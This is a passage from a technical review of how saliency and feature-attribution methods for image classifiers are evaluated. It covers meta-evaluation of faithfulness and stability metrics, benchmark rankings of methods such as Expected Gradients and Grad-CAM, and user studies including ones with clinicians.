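| Maximum sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Randomised weights | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The result for faithfulness correlation is the most damaging. Its 0.34 is about what chance would give, because the test compared three attribution methods and a random reshuffle of three leaves each in its place a third of the time. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the cause is the metric's known dependence on its settings. The metric also draws random sets of pixels, so using more sets might make it steadier. Pointing game scores hardly changed under serious damage, probably because many objects fill so much of the picture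 that even a bad map peaks inside the outline.

The "serious disturbance" half of the test is open to objection. The tester computes a new explanation for the damaged model, and a good method should describe a damaged model as faithfully as an intact one, so a valid faithfulness metric need not fall. A map can also be just as concise after the damage, so entropy's result of 0.17 isn't clearly a fault.

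An otherwise ideal metric would reach an overall score of only about 0.88, because p-values average 0.5 when nothing has changed. The ranks after trivial disturbance are the most useful part of the procedure, because no interpretation of faithfulness implies that invisible noise should reorder the methods. Hedström and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't establish validity.

### Checking the stability metrics

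Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, tested maximum and average sensitivity in two cases where the correct result was known. The first case used a decision tree, which reaches its output by checking single pixels in sequence, so its exact explanation can be read from the path it takes. Both metrics gave 0, as expected. In the second case, the researchers replaced both the explanations and the predictions with random noise. They expected a value of 1, meaning complete instability, but the metrics gave 0.011 and 0.010, meaning almost perfect stability. They conclude that both metrics are unreliable.

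The second result probably doesn't show that the metrics' definitions are flawed. Two maps of 100 by 100 pixels, filled with independent noise of the kind used in the test, have a Euclidean distance of about 141, so a value near 0.01 must come from rescaling the maps or reusing the same noise. Both studies led by Stassin also found that random maps ranked poorly on these metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the result to a rule that admits only neighbours with similar predictions, but the formulas in their paper limit the distance between the images instead. The result more likely shows that a metric's software implementation needs testing with noise before anyone relies on it.

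### A reliable metric that measures the wrong thing

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies Krippendorff's alpha to another family of metrics, computed on a mosaic of four photographs, two of them from the class being explained. Precision is the share of a map's positive scores that falls on those two photographs. Recall is the share of the total absolute score within those two photographs that is positive.

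Alpha for precision on ImageNet mosaics was 0.71 with ResNet-50, well above anything Tomsett and colleagues found, and 0.56 with VGG11, a smaller convolutional network. With ResNet-50, alpha for precision dropped to 0.25 on mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. Alpha for recall, which Fresz and colleagues could calculate only for the four methods with negative scores, reached 0.98 on the same dogs.

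Recall's near-perfect consistency probably has little to do with whether the explanations are correct. A method that gives no negative scores has a recall of 1 wherever it puts its positive scores, and one of the four methods gave hardly any negative scores. Recall therefore reliably measures how a method uses signs. Fresz and colleagues point out that precision can also mislead, because a map that highlights a single pixel in the right photograph gets a perfect score. They call the whole framework "shaky" because there is no known truth at any level to check against.

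### Faulty metrics or several properties

Faithfulness metrics may disagree because they measure one property badly, or because "faithfulness" covers several properties. Shanklin and colleagues argued for the second reading in November 2026. They rewrote eight metrics in a common form and sorted them into three families:

- Correspondence: the scores should predict or track changes in the output, as in infidelity and faithfulness correlation.
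- Dependence: changing the highest-scoring parts should change the output, as in pixel flipping.
- Retained support: the highest-scoring parts should be enough to keep the output high, as in insertion.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that we can judge accuracy only against a definite claim, and a heatmap doesn't come with one. The same map can mean "the model needs these pixels" or "these pixels are enough". Each rewritten formula ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does, so they conclude that the metrics define different quantities instead of measuring one quantity with different errors. But a badly designed metric could also be rewritten exactly. The rewriting proves that the formulas differ, but showing that each one measures something worth knowing takes a separate argument.

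Insertion and deletion can conflict even without measurement error. In the earlier example with two eyes, ranking both eyes first was best on both tests, but some models have no such ranking. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it sees both eyes or both ears, and 0 otherwise. A map that ranks the eyes first and the ears last has an insertion area of 0.625, the best possible, because the two eyes are enough for the model to output 1. Its deletion area is also 0.625, the worst possible, because the model still outputs 1 after the eyes are gone, as long as both ears remain. A map that ranks one eye and one ear first has an area of 0.375 on both tests, which is the best possible for deletion but the worst for insertion.

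*DeepFaith* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including deletion and insertion. The proof assumes a fixed negative relation between the effect of removing parts and the effect of keeping them, and its conditions can't hold for the model with eyes and ears. Even when the conditions hold, the metrics only have to agree on the best map. They can still differ in how they rank imperfect maps, which are what real methods produce.

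If the metrics disagree because of measurement error, better measurement should make them agree more. This happened when Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels less conspicuously, which made the two orders of removal rank the methods much more similarly. If the metrics disagree because they measure different properties, those in the same family should agree more than those in different families. Stassin and colleagues' results for convolutional networks partly fit this, since the two correlation metrics agreed on ImageNet and the two removal metrics agreed on CIFAR-10, with a tau of 0.79.

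Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Measuring several properties can't explain why a single metric gives contradictory results when removed pixels are filled with white instead of black, unless the user has a reason to care about the colour. Other settings are less clear. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the size of the removed regions and whether the tester tracks the predicted or the correct class. The choice of class changes what the metric measures, while the size of the regions may also change it or may only add error.

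Networks trained on images with missing parts, such as those for FunnyBirds, would allow a cleaner test. Each bird has only five parts, so a tester can also try every combination instead of sampling. If the metrics still disagreed, unfamiliar images and sampling error could not be the cause.

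## Large comparisons of methods on real image models

Different explanation methods often contradict each other when run on the same ordinary classifier. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, of whom 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

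The data scientists looked at whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't compare raw scores, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value mean different things. Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. If three of the top five match, it is 0.6. Stricter versions count only the features that also match in rank or sign.

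On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001. The first two methods scored whole regions of the image, and the other two scored single pixels. This difference may partly explain the gap, since two maps can highlight the same part of a picture and still rank its thousands of pixels differently. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that disagreement depends on how finely a method divides the image.

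In a separate online study, people saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. In 86% of responses, they either resolved the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve it.

### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Agreement between methods makes a highlight more trustworthy only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each highlight the wrong region in 20% of images. Both are wrong in 4% of images if their errors are independent, but in 20% if they have the same flaw.

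Related methods tend to agree. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between gradients and SmoothGrad, and between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but strong disagreement between gradients and Integrated Gradients. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give identical scores, so running the second adds no evidence.

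Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, report the same error in guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two related methods that discard negative values on the way back through the network. They compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random other class. On ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.98 for guided backpropagation and 1.00 for deconvolution, so the maps hardly depended on the class. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 84% and 78% of images, respectively, although both methods had a faithfulness correlation of about zero. Someone who ran both would probably see the same object highlighted twice and learn little about why the model chose its label.

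Agreement can also come from the way the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. Agreement alone doesn't show that this training makes the model simpler and easier to explain, though it might.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because importance has no unique mathematical definition, as *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) also notes. Agreement between methods that work differently, such as occlusion and Integrated Gradients, is some evidence that a region matters, but agreement within a family of methods is much weaker evidence.

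### Ranking 17 methods with 20 metrics

Benchmarks score each method with metrics instead of relying on agreement between methods. The LATEC benchmark, by Klein and colleagues, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for sensitivity and three for complexity. It uses flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three data sets and three models for each. This gives 7,560 combinations, 2,700 of them for flat images. The flat images are ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial photographs, and the models used for them are two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

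Klein and colleagues don't average the raw scores. A correlation can't exceed 1, while infidelity has no upper limit, so a few extreme values could decide the result. They use ranks instead:

1. Take the median score over 50 images for each combination of method, metric, model and data set.
2. Average these medians over the models and data sets.
3. Rank the methods on each metric.
4. Report each method's average rank, and the spread of its ranks as a measure of how far the metrics disagree.

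Ranks make the metrics comparable, but they don't show how large the differences between methods are or whether any method is good in absolute terms. The method ranked first did better than the other 16, but its maps may still be unfaithful.

Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics for the same criterion agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), the metrics passed this test in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. The metrics agreed much more often about KernelSHAP, but mainly that it was poor. It ranked 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images.

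A method's rank can depend heavily on the choice of metric. The attention method of Chefer and colleagues ranked first on pixel flipping, on the removal of square regions and on ROAD, but 16th or 17th on three other faithfulness metrics. Occlusion ranked third on the removal of square regions but 16th on pixel flipping. Klein and colleagues explain that occlusion also works by covering square regions, so the region-removal test closely resembles the method itself.

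The table gives some of the average ranks for flat images. In each cell, the first number is the rank among 14 methods on the convolutional networks, and the second is the rank among 17 on the transformer. Lower ranks are better. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1.5 | 13.5 / 15.5 |
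| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 / 3 | 4.5 / 3 | 7.5 / 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 / 6.5 | 8 / 5 | 5 / 3 |
| Gradient | 11.5 / 11.5 | 6 / 1.5 | 10 / 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 / 9.5 | 2 / 12.5 | 12 / 10 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 11.5 / 16.5 | 2 / 14 | 3.5 / 2 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | – / 2 | – / 7.5 | – / 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | – / 4 | – / 10 | – / 15.5 |

Expected Gradients did best on faithfulness and was among the best on sensitivity, and Klein and colleagues recommend it as a first choice in many situations. Within faithfulness, it came first on insertion but only 11th on infidelity. It was near the bottom on complexity, and no method led on all three criteria. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) found a similar trade-off in models that locate objects, where the method whose maps fell on the object most often was the least faithful of the three tested.

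The poor results for LIME and KernelSHAP may reflect the small number of samples more than the methods themselves. Klein and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but their published settings allow each method only ten altered images, and ten outputs can't determine 196 separate weights.

Klein and colleagues also added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five methods and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness. This contradicts the results of Hooker and colleagues, whose retraining test favours smooth maps.

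### Why compact maps count as complex

Klein and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and attention maps ranked as more complex than maps made of scattered pixels, although they look simpler. LATEC's three complexity metrics, which include entropy and the Gini index, don't account for pixel positions, so a map gets a better score for highlighting few pixels, even if they are spread over the whole picture.

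For example, in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a compact blob that covers 20 of the 196 patches, or 5,120 pixels, with equal scores has an entropy of $\ln 5120$, about 8.5. A second map that gives equal scores to 500 pixels scattered at random has an entropy of $\ln 500$, about 6.2. The scattered map also scores better on the Gini index, with 0.99 against 0.90. Yet a person could describe the blob as "the bird's head" and would have no short description of the 500 scattered pixels.

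Adding up the scores within each patch first, as Saifullah and colleagues do, reverses the order. The blob's entropy falls to $\ln 20$, about 3.0, while the scattered pixels, which land in most of the patches, have an entropy of about 5.1. The result still depends on patch size and doesn't show that people understand the blob better.

Klein and colleagues suggest that the metrics may work for the small images researchers first used them on, but not for larger ones. They recommend either new metrics or studies with people. Until those exist, Expected Gradients' last place on complexity is weak evidence that its maps are hard to read.

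### From photographs to medical scans

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The study used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. Each method's result is its average rank over six metrics: insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity and two that measure how quickly the prediction recovers as the top-ranked regions of a blurred image become sharp again.

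In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had the best average rank on ImageNet, 2.67, and the worst on CT scans, 7.78. The exact figures are uncertain, because the supplement gives Grad-CAM a rank of 4.50 on ImageNet, behind guided backpropagation at 3.83, and an average rank of 8.1 across the three sets of CT scans. Grad-CAM does much worse on CT scans in both sets of figures, but the drop is smaller in the supplement.

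An average rank can also hide a difference that matters to the user. On the transformer, the supplement's ImageNet scores give Grad-CAM and a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad the same average rank, 3.33. But the combination was more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.15 compared with 0.40 for Grad-CAM, which tied by doing better on insertion and the two recovery measures. A user whose images vary slightly from one scan to the next might strongly prefer the more stable method. The main table lists different averages for this pair, 2.17 and 5.17, although the supplement's scores do produce a tie.

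There are other reasons for caution about the medical results:

- The two recovery measures have identical values throughout the supplement's ImageNet and ResNet-50 results, so the average counts one measurement twice.
- On the retinal and tissue images, the ResNet-50 put practically every image in one class, and both recovery measures were 0.500 for every method.
- Many of the medical images were small, and Kowsar and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels.

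The sensitivity scores for occlusion also look doubtful. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the score was exactly 0, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to the sliding window's fixed path. But the map can still change with the image when the path is fixed, and occlusion scored 0.898 on one set of CT scans.

### Do rankings transfer between architectures?

Klein and colleagues conclude that rankings usually carry over to other data sets and architectures, except for layer-wise relevance propagation and the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the architecture. In their study, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 and near the bottom on the transformer, while occlusion came first on CLIP.

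The published ranks conflict less than these conclusions do. For the 14 methods that Klein and colleagues applied to both architectures, the rank correlation between the convolutional networks and the transformer is 0.72 for faithfulness and 0.35 for sensitivity. Without the exceptions they name, these correlations rise to 0.84 and 0.90. In Kowsar and colleagues' overall ranks, the correlation between ResNet-50 and the transformer is 0.35, rising to 0.67 without SmoothGrad, which is not in LATEC's main ranking. Leaving out the methods whose ranks changed most will raise a correlation, but in both studies a few methods account for much of the change. Whether rankings seem to transfer between architectures therefore depends partly on which methods a study includes.

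The studies still disagree about Grad-CAM. Moving from convolutional networks to a transformer made its faithfulness rank worse in LATEC, from 3 to 9.5, but improved its overall rank in the other study, from fourth to first. Several differences in design could explain this:

- **Implementation.** On transformers, Klein and colleagues used the absolute values of the features that Grad-CAM combines, because the maps would otherwise often be empty. This can mix evidence for a class with evidence against it. Kowsar and colleagues describe the usual version, which sets negative values to zero.
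- **Competitors.** Six of the 11 methods in the second study are versions of Integrated Gradients. LATEC has more variety, including attention methods that did well on the transformer.
- **Metrics.** On ImageNet, Grad-CAM led on insertion and both recovery measures, which make up half of the average in the second study. LATEC's faithfulness rank combines 11 metrics.
- **Training.** Kowsar and colleagues took their medical models from different sources, so the networks differ in training as well as architecture.

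Neither study isolates the effect of architecture. Isolating it would require training several networks of each design on the same data in the same way and applying the same version of Grad-CAM to all of them.

### Curved paths and averaged baselines

Some recent methods replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one produced by an image generator, a network that turns noise into pictures step by step. The idea is that the images along the path will look more natural to the classifier. But these methods also replace the black baseline with noise, so an improvement could come from either change. Kavak and Wachinger separated the two by writing any path from a baseline $x'$ to an image $x$ as

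$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\xi_t$ is the deviation from the straight line. By completeness, bending the path can't change the total credit, only move it from one pixel to another, and it can do this only if the pixels interact. For $x_1x_2$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the credit evenly, while a path that raises $x_1$ first gives all of it to $x_2$.

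Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on three collections of photographs and two networks, using nine metrics. With one generator, straightening the path while keeping its endpoints improved the result in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened it in 3. With the other generator, it improved the result in 10, worsened it in 13, and made no detectable difference in the rest. The generators also produce a separate baseline for each image. Shuffling these baselines among the images improved the result in 33 of 96 comparisons and worsened it in 7, so matching baselines to images had no consistent benefit.

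Averaging over several baselines helped much more. The table shows results averaged over the three collections and two networks.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Better of the two generator methods | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Integrated Gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
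| Integrated Gradients, average of 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The last method is Kavak and Wachinger's own. It came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, but it needs 16 times as many gradient computations as the version with one baseline. The removal tests may favour it, because they fill removed pixels with the average colour, which is closer to the centre of the noise than to black. That can't explain its whole lead, because its maps also changed most with the class being explained, in a test that removes no pixels.

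These results fit LATEC's. The two methods that ranked highest there for faithfulness on convolutional networks, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, both average over baselines. Kowsar and colleagues tested neither method. Still, the top method in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison had a faithfulness correlation of only 0.21, and every other method was below 0.08.

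## Studies of whether explanations help people

Insertion area and infidelity are computed without anyone looking at the heatmap, so a method can score highest on a benchmark without helping people. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people a task and comparing those who see explanations with those who don't. In one common design, participants study a few images along with the model's answers, then predict its answers on new images. In another, they see an image and the model's answer, and decide whether the answer is right. In a third, they look for a bias in the model, such as the hospital model's reliance on the scanner mark.

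The most useful way to test whether a heatmap helps is to compare people who see the model's answer and a heatmap with people who see only the answer. Comparing them with people working alone is less useful because a good model's answer usually improves performance even without a heatmap. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites a 2022 review of many kinds of explanation, which found that AI help with explanations was better than no AI help, but found no benefit over the same help without explanations.

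Müller's review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or did harm. They helped more often when people had to assess the model than when they had to classify the image. In tasks about the model, the maps helped mostly on images the model got wrong, while in tasks about the image, they helped mostly on images the model got right. The result for image tasks could also arise if the maps simply made people agree with the model more often. The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect.

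### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, wanted to know whether the scores that researchers use to rank heatmaps predict how useful the heatmaps are. They recruited 320 people online. Each participant saw an image with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct, for 30 scored images. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of these:

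- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximise the class score
- a map from a salient-object detector, which marks the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

The table shows how often participants were right.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
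|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did about as well with a heatmap that ignored the model as with the two kinds that explained it, with no significant differences among the three. On dog breeds, people who used Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people with no explanation, and also worse than people with the map that ignored the model.

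The mix of images affects these averages. The model had misclassified two thirds of the images in the pool, half of them because Nguyen and colleagues had altered them to mislead it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group was on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered images in their natural proportions, where heatmaps did better. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 84.8% with the confidence score alone to as much as 88.8% with a heatmap. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence reached 80.8%. On dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule, probably because few of them could tell similar breeds apart.

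*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how readily people believe wrong predictions that come with explanations. It included 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM, BagNet and two models that compare parts of an image with typical training examples. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to believe wrong predictions confirmation bias. The maps did little to expose errors, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish whether the maps caused people to believe the wrong predictions.

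In the second task, participants saw four possible answers for one image, each with its own heatmap but no class name, and tried to pick the correct one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and only 26.4% when it was wrong. On the images the model got wrong, they were better at identifying the class it had chosen, succeeding 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore contained some information about what the model had predicted, but very little about whether the prediction was correct.

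Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk uses, such as driving.

### Predicting the model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can learn a model's rules from heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without heatmaps, since a heatmap could give away the answer. One group saw no heatmaps in either phase, and a control group studied maps of whatever stood out in the image, computed without the model.

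For a method studied on $K$ images, the usefulness score is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{a participant who saw the maps predicts the model's answer})}{P(\text{a participant who saw no maps predicts the model's answer})}$$

A value above 1 means the maps helped. The study collected data from 1,150 people, of whom about 240 per scenario (30 per group) passed the screening. The table combines the three rounds.

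| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first scenario, a search for bias, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's answers 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the second scenario, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to most people. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave a smaller but significant benefit.

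The third scenario used two kinds of fox that an ImageNet model often confuses, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. A highlight on the background of a husky photograph is enough to suggest that the model relies on snow, but a highlight on a fox's ears doesn't show whether it relies on their size, shape or colour. A computer measure of visual similarity supports this explanation, since the highlighted regions of the two classes were most alike in the cases where the maps were least useful. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three pairs of classes that also differ in many other ways.

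### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Nguyen and colleagues compared their participants' accuracy on each image with three localisation scores, including the pointing game. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Correlations for the other combinations of method and data set ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between localisation scores and people's confidence in a prediction. These results are evidence against using overlap with the object to measure how useful an explanation is, but neither study tested faithfulness metrics.

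Colin and colleagues tested one faithfulness metric, the deletion score, and found that it didn't predict usefulness. In the two scenarios where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. They suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful, but the evidence for this is thin because they compared only six methods in each scenario and used a single metric. The deletion score is also affected by the damage that removing pixels does to an image, so the methods it ranked highest may not have been the most faithful.

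### Which property helps with which task

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built explanations to have particular properties, since comparing named methods doesn't show why one of them helped. One kind was as faithful as possible. The others were sparse (with many scores set to zero), robust (the same for similar inputs), or both, and as faithful as those limits allowed. The researchers first tried the explanations on simulated users, then tested the resulting predictions on 156 people who had passed comprehension checks.

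The participants diagnosed imaginary aliens from a few measurements, so they had no prior knowledge to draw on. The explanations were lists of scores rather than heatmaps. There were three tasks:

- Auditing: decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement.
- "What if": decide whether a patient's risk score would rise or fall if one measurement changed.
- Prediction: work out the diagnosis, with or without time pressure.

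Faithful explanations were clearly better for auditing than each of the other three kinds. The forbidden measurement often had only a small influence, which a sparse explanation could leave out. One participant with sparse explanations noticed that the forbidden measurement had a score of zero even when the doctor had used it.

For "what if" questions, the simulation favoured robust explanations. The function in this task had a steady trend with small ripples, like the earlier example of $t + 0.001\sin(5000t)$. The most faithful explanation followed the ripple at the patient's exact values, while the robust one gave the trend, which matters more for larger changes to those values. This result depends on measuring faithfulness close to the input. Over a wider range, the robust explanation may describe the function better.

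Among all participants, robust explanations were significantly better only than sparse ones. Unexpectedly, they succeeded partly because some participants ignored the explanations, which never changed, and worked out the trend from the practice cases.

Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, 7 were significant among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half of each group. The higher count shows what people can do once they learn to use an explanation, but selecting participants by their results also removes much of the variation, so the differences look more certain than they are. The median group had only ten people, participants did not look at images, and Nofshin and colleagues deliberately chose functions for which the properties conflict. The link between auditing and faithfulness is the best supported.

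### Are simpler maps easier to use?

*xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, states the usual assumption that a good heatmap focuses on a few distinct areas and so has low entropy. This is a claim about what helps people, and there is little direct evidence for it.

Colin and colleagues measured each map's complexity by how well it compresses as a JPEG. Unlike pixel-wise entropy, this measure reflects how the scores are arranged. For huskies and wolves, simpler maps were more useful, and the simplest method was the most useful. For leaves, the result was inconclusive. Plain gradients, whose maps tend to look noisy, were among the most useful methods there, perhaps because the model relied on fine details such as veins that a coarse map can't show. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

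Nofshin and colleagues expected sparse explanations to help people predict a diagnosis under time pressure, because such explanations require less arithmetic. Sparse explanations had no significant advantage among all participants, but they worked better than fully faithful ones in the better-performing half. Sparsity may therefore help when people have little time and the model actually depends on few inputs, but in the auditing task it hid what people were looking for.

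Noise can also make a map unusable. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because the maps were too noisy to help anyone. But a smooth map can be too vague. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlighted much of a dog's body without picking out a feature that identified the breed. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged heatmaps for a muscle disease, and their complaints included highlights that were "very broad and generic". People seem to need a map detailed enough for the decision they have to make, and these findings don't support simply choosing the map with the lowest entropy.

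### Studies with clinicians

Most of these participants were not experts in the subject of the images. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as lung lesions, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally matched the first two radiologists' outlines better than six other attribution methods did. However, it overlapped with those outlines about a quarter less than the benchmark radiologists' markings did on average, and about three quarters less for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complicated in shape or present in several places, although Grad-CAM did better than the benchmark radiologists on two of the ten findings.

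This experiment measures plausibility, and Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match could come from either the model or the attribution method. No radiologist used the maps to make a diagnosis. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examined a more practical use, detecting a model's mistakes. At three sites, overlap between the heatmap and a box drawn around the abnormality was not evidence that the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists did not use the maps in that study either.

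When clinicians use explanations, the results are mixed. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations that compared the image with typical examples. The clinicians felt more confident with the explanations, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Some gave less accurate estimates than they had without explanations.

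A much larger study had 457 clinicians diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The drop includes the effect of the model's bad advice, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse. But the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. Adebayo and colleagues' participants similarly failed to find shortcuts that nobody had told them about.

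Whether explanations help may depend on the user's experience and the type of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. It also cites a 2024 study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on typical examples. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite when 11 machine-learning researchers judged ImageNet labels. The researchers were right 77% of the time with similar training images and 68% with Grad-CAM. With so few people and such different tasks, these results don't establish which type is better.

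Surveys of which explanations people prefer are a poor substitute for these experiments. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report as the best explanation. Across all the types of explanation tested, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

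### Is usefulness what finally matters?

Many researchers think explanations should be judged by whether they help people. Colin and colleagues argue that the purpose of explanation methods is to help people understand their models, so researchers should measure that directly. Müller prefers measures of performance to ratings because people often like explanations that don't help them. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, adds that even a perfect metric would not be enough, because users look at the map and may draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a heatmap helps radiologists find more tumours, their patients have little reason to care whether it reflects the model's reasoning.

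A misleading heatmap can also raise performance. Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans, and a radiologist without heatmaps accepts 85% of its correct answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. The radiologist's decisions are then right 83.5% of the time. A false but persuasive heatmap that led the radiologist to accept every answer would raise this to 90%, and the map would appear helpful in a user study. At a new hospital where the model is right on only 60% of scans, the same radiologist would be right 79% of the time without the map and 60% with it. The map helped at the first hospital only because the model there was right so often.

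A user study therefore supports claims about the task, users and mix of images it tested, but not about faithfulness. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, for example, salient-object maps did as well on ImageNet as maps that explained the model. Colin and colleagues' design comes closer to testing faithfulness, because participants who can predict the model's output on new images must have learned something true about its behaviour. However, they may have learned it from the images themselves after a map drew their attention to the right place. An explanation that fails to help people may still be faithful. For example, a perfectly faithful map may highlight a fox's ears without helping people see which feature of the ears matters to the model.

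## Explanations of vision-language models

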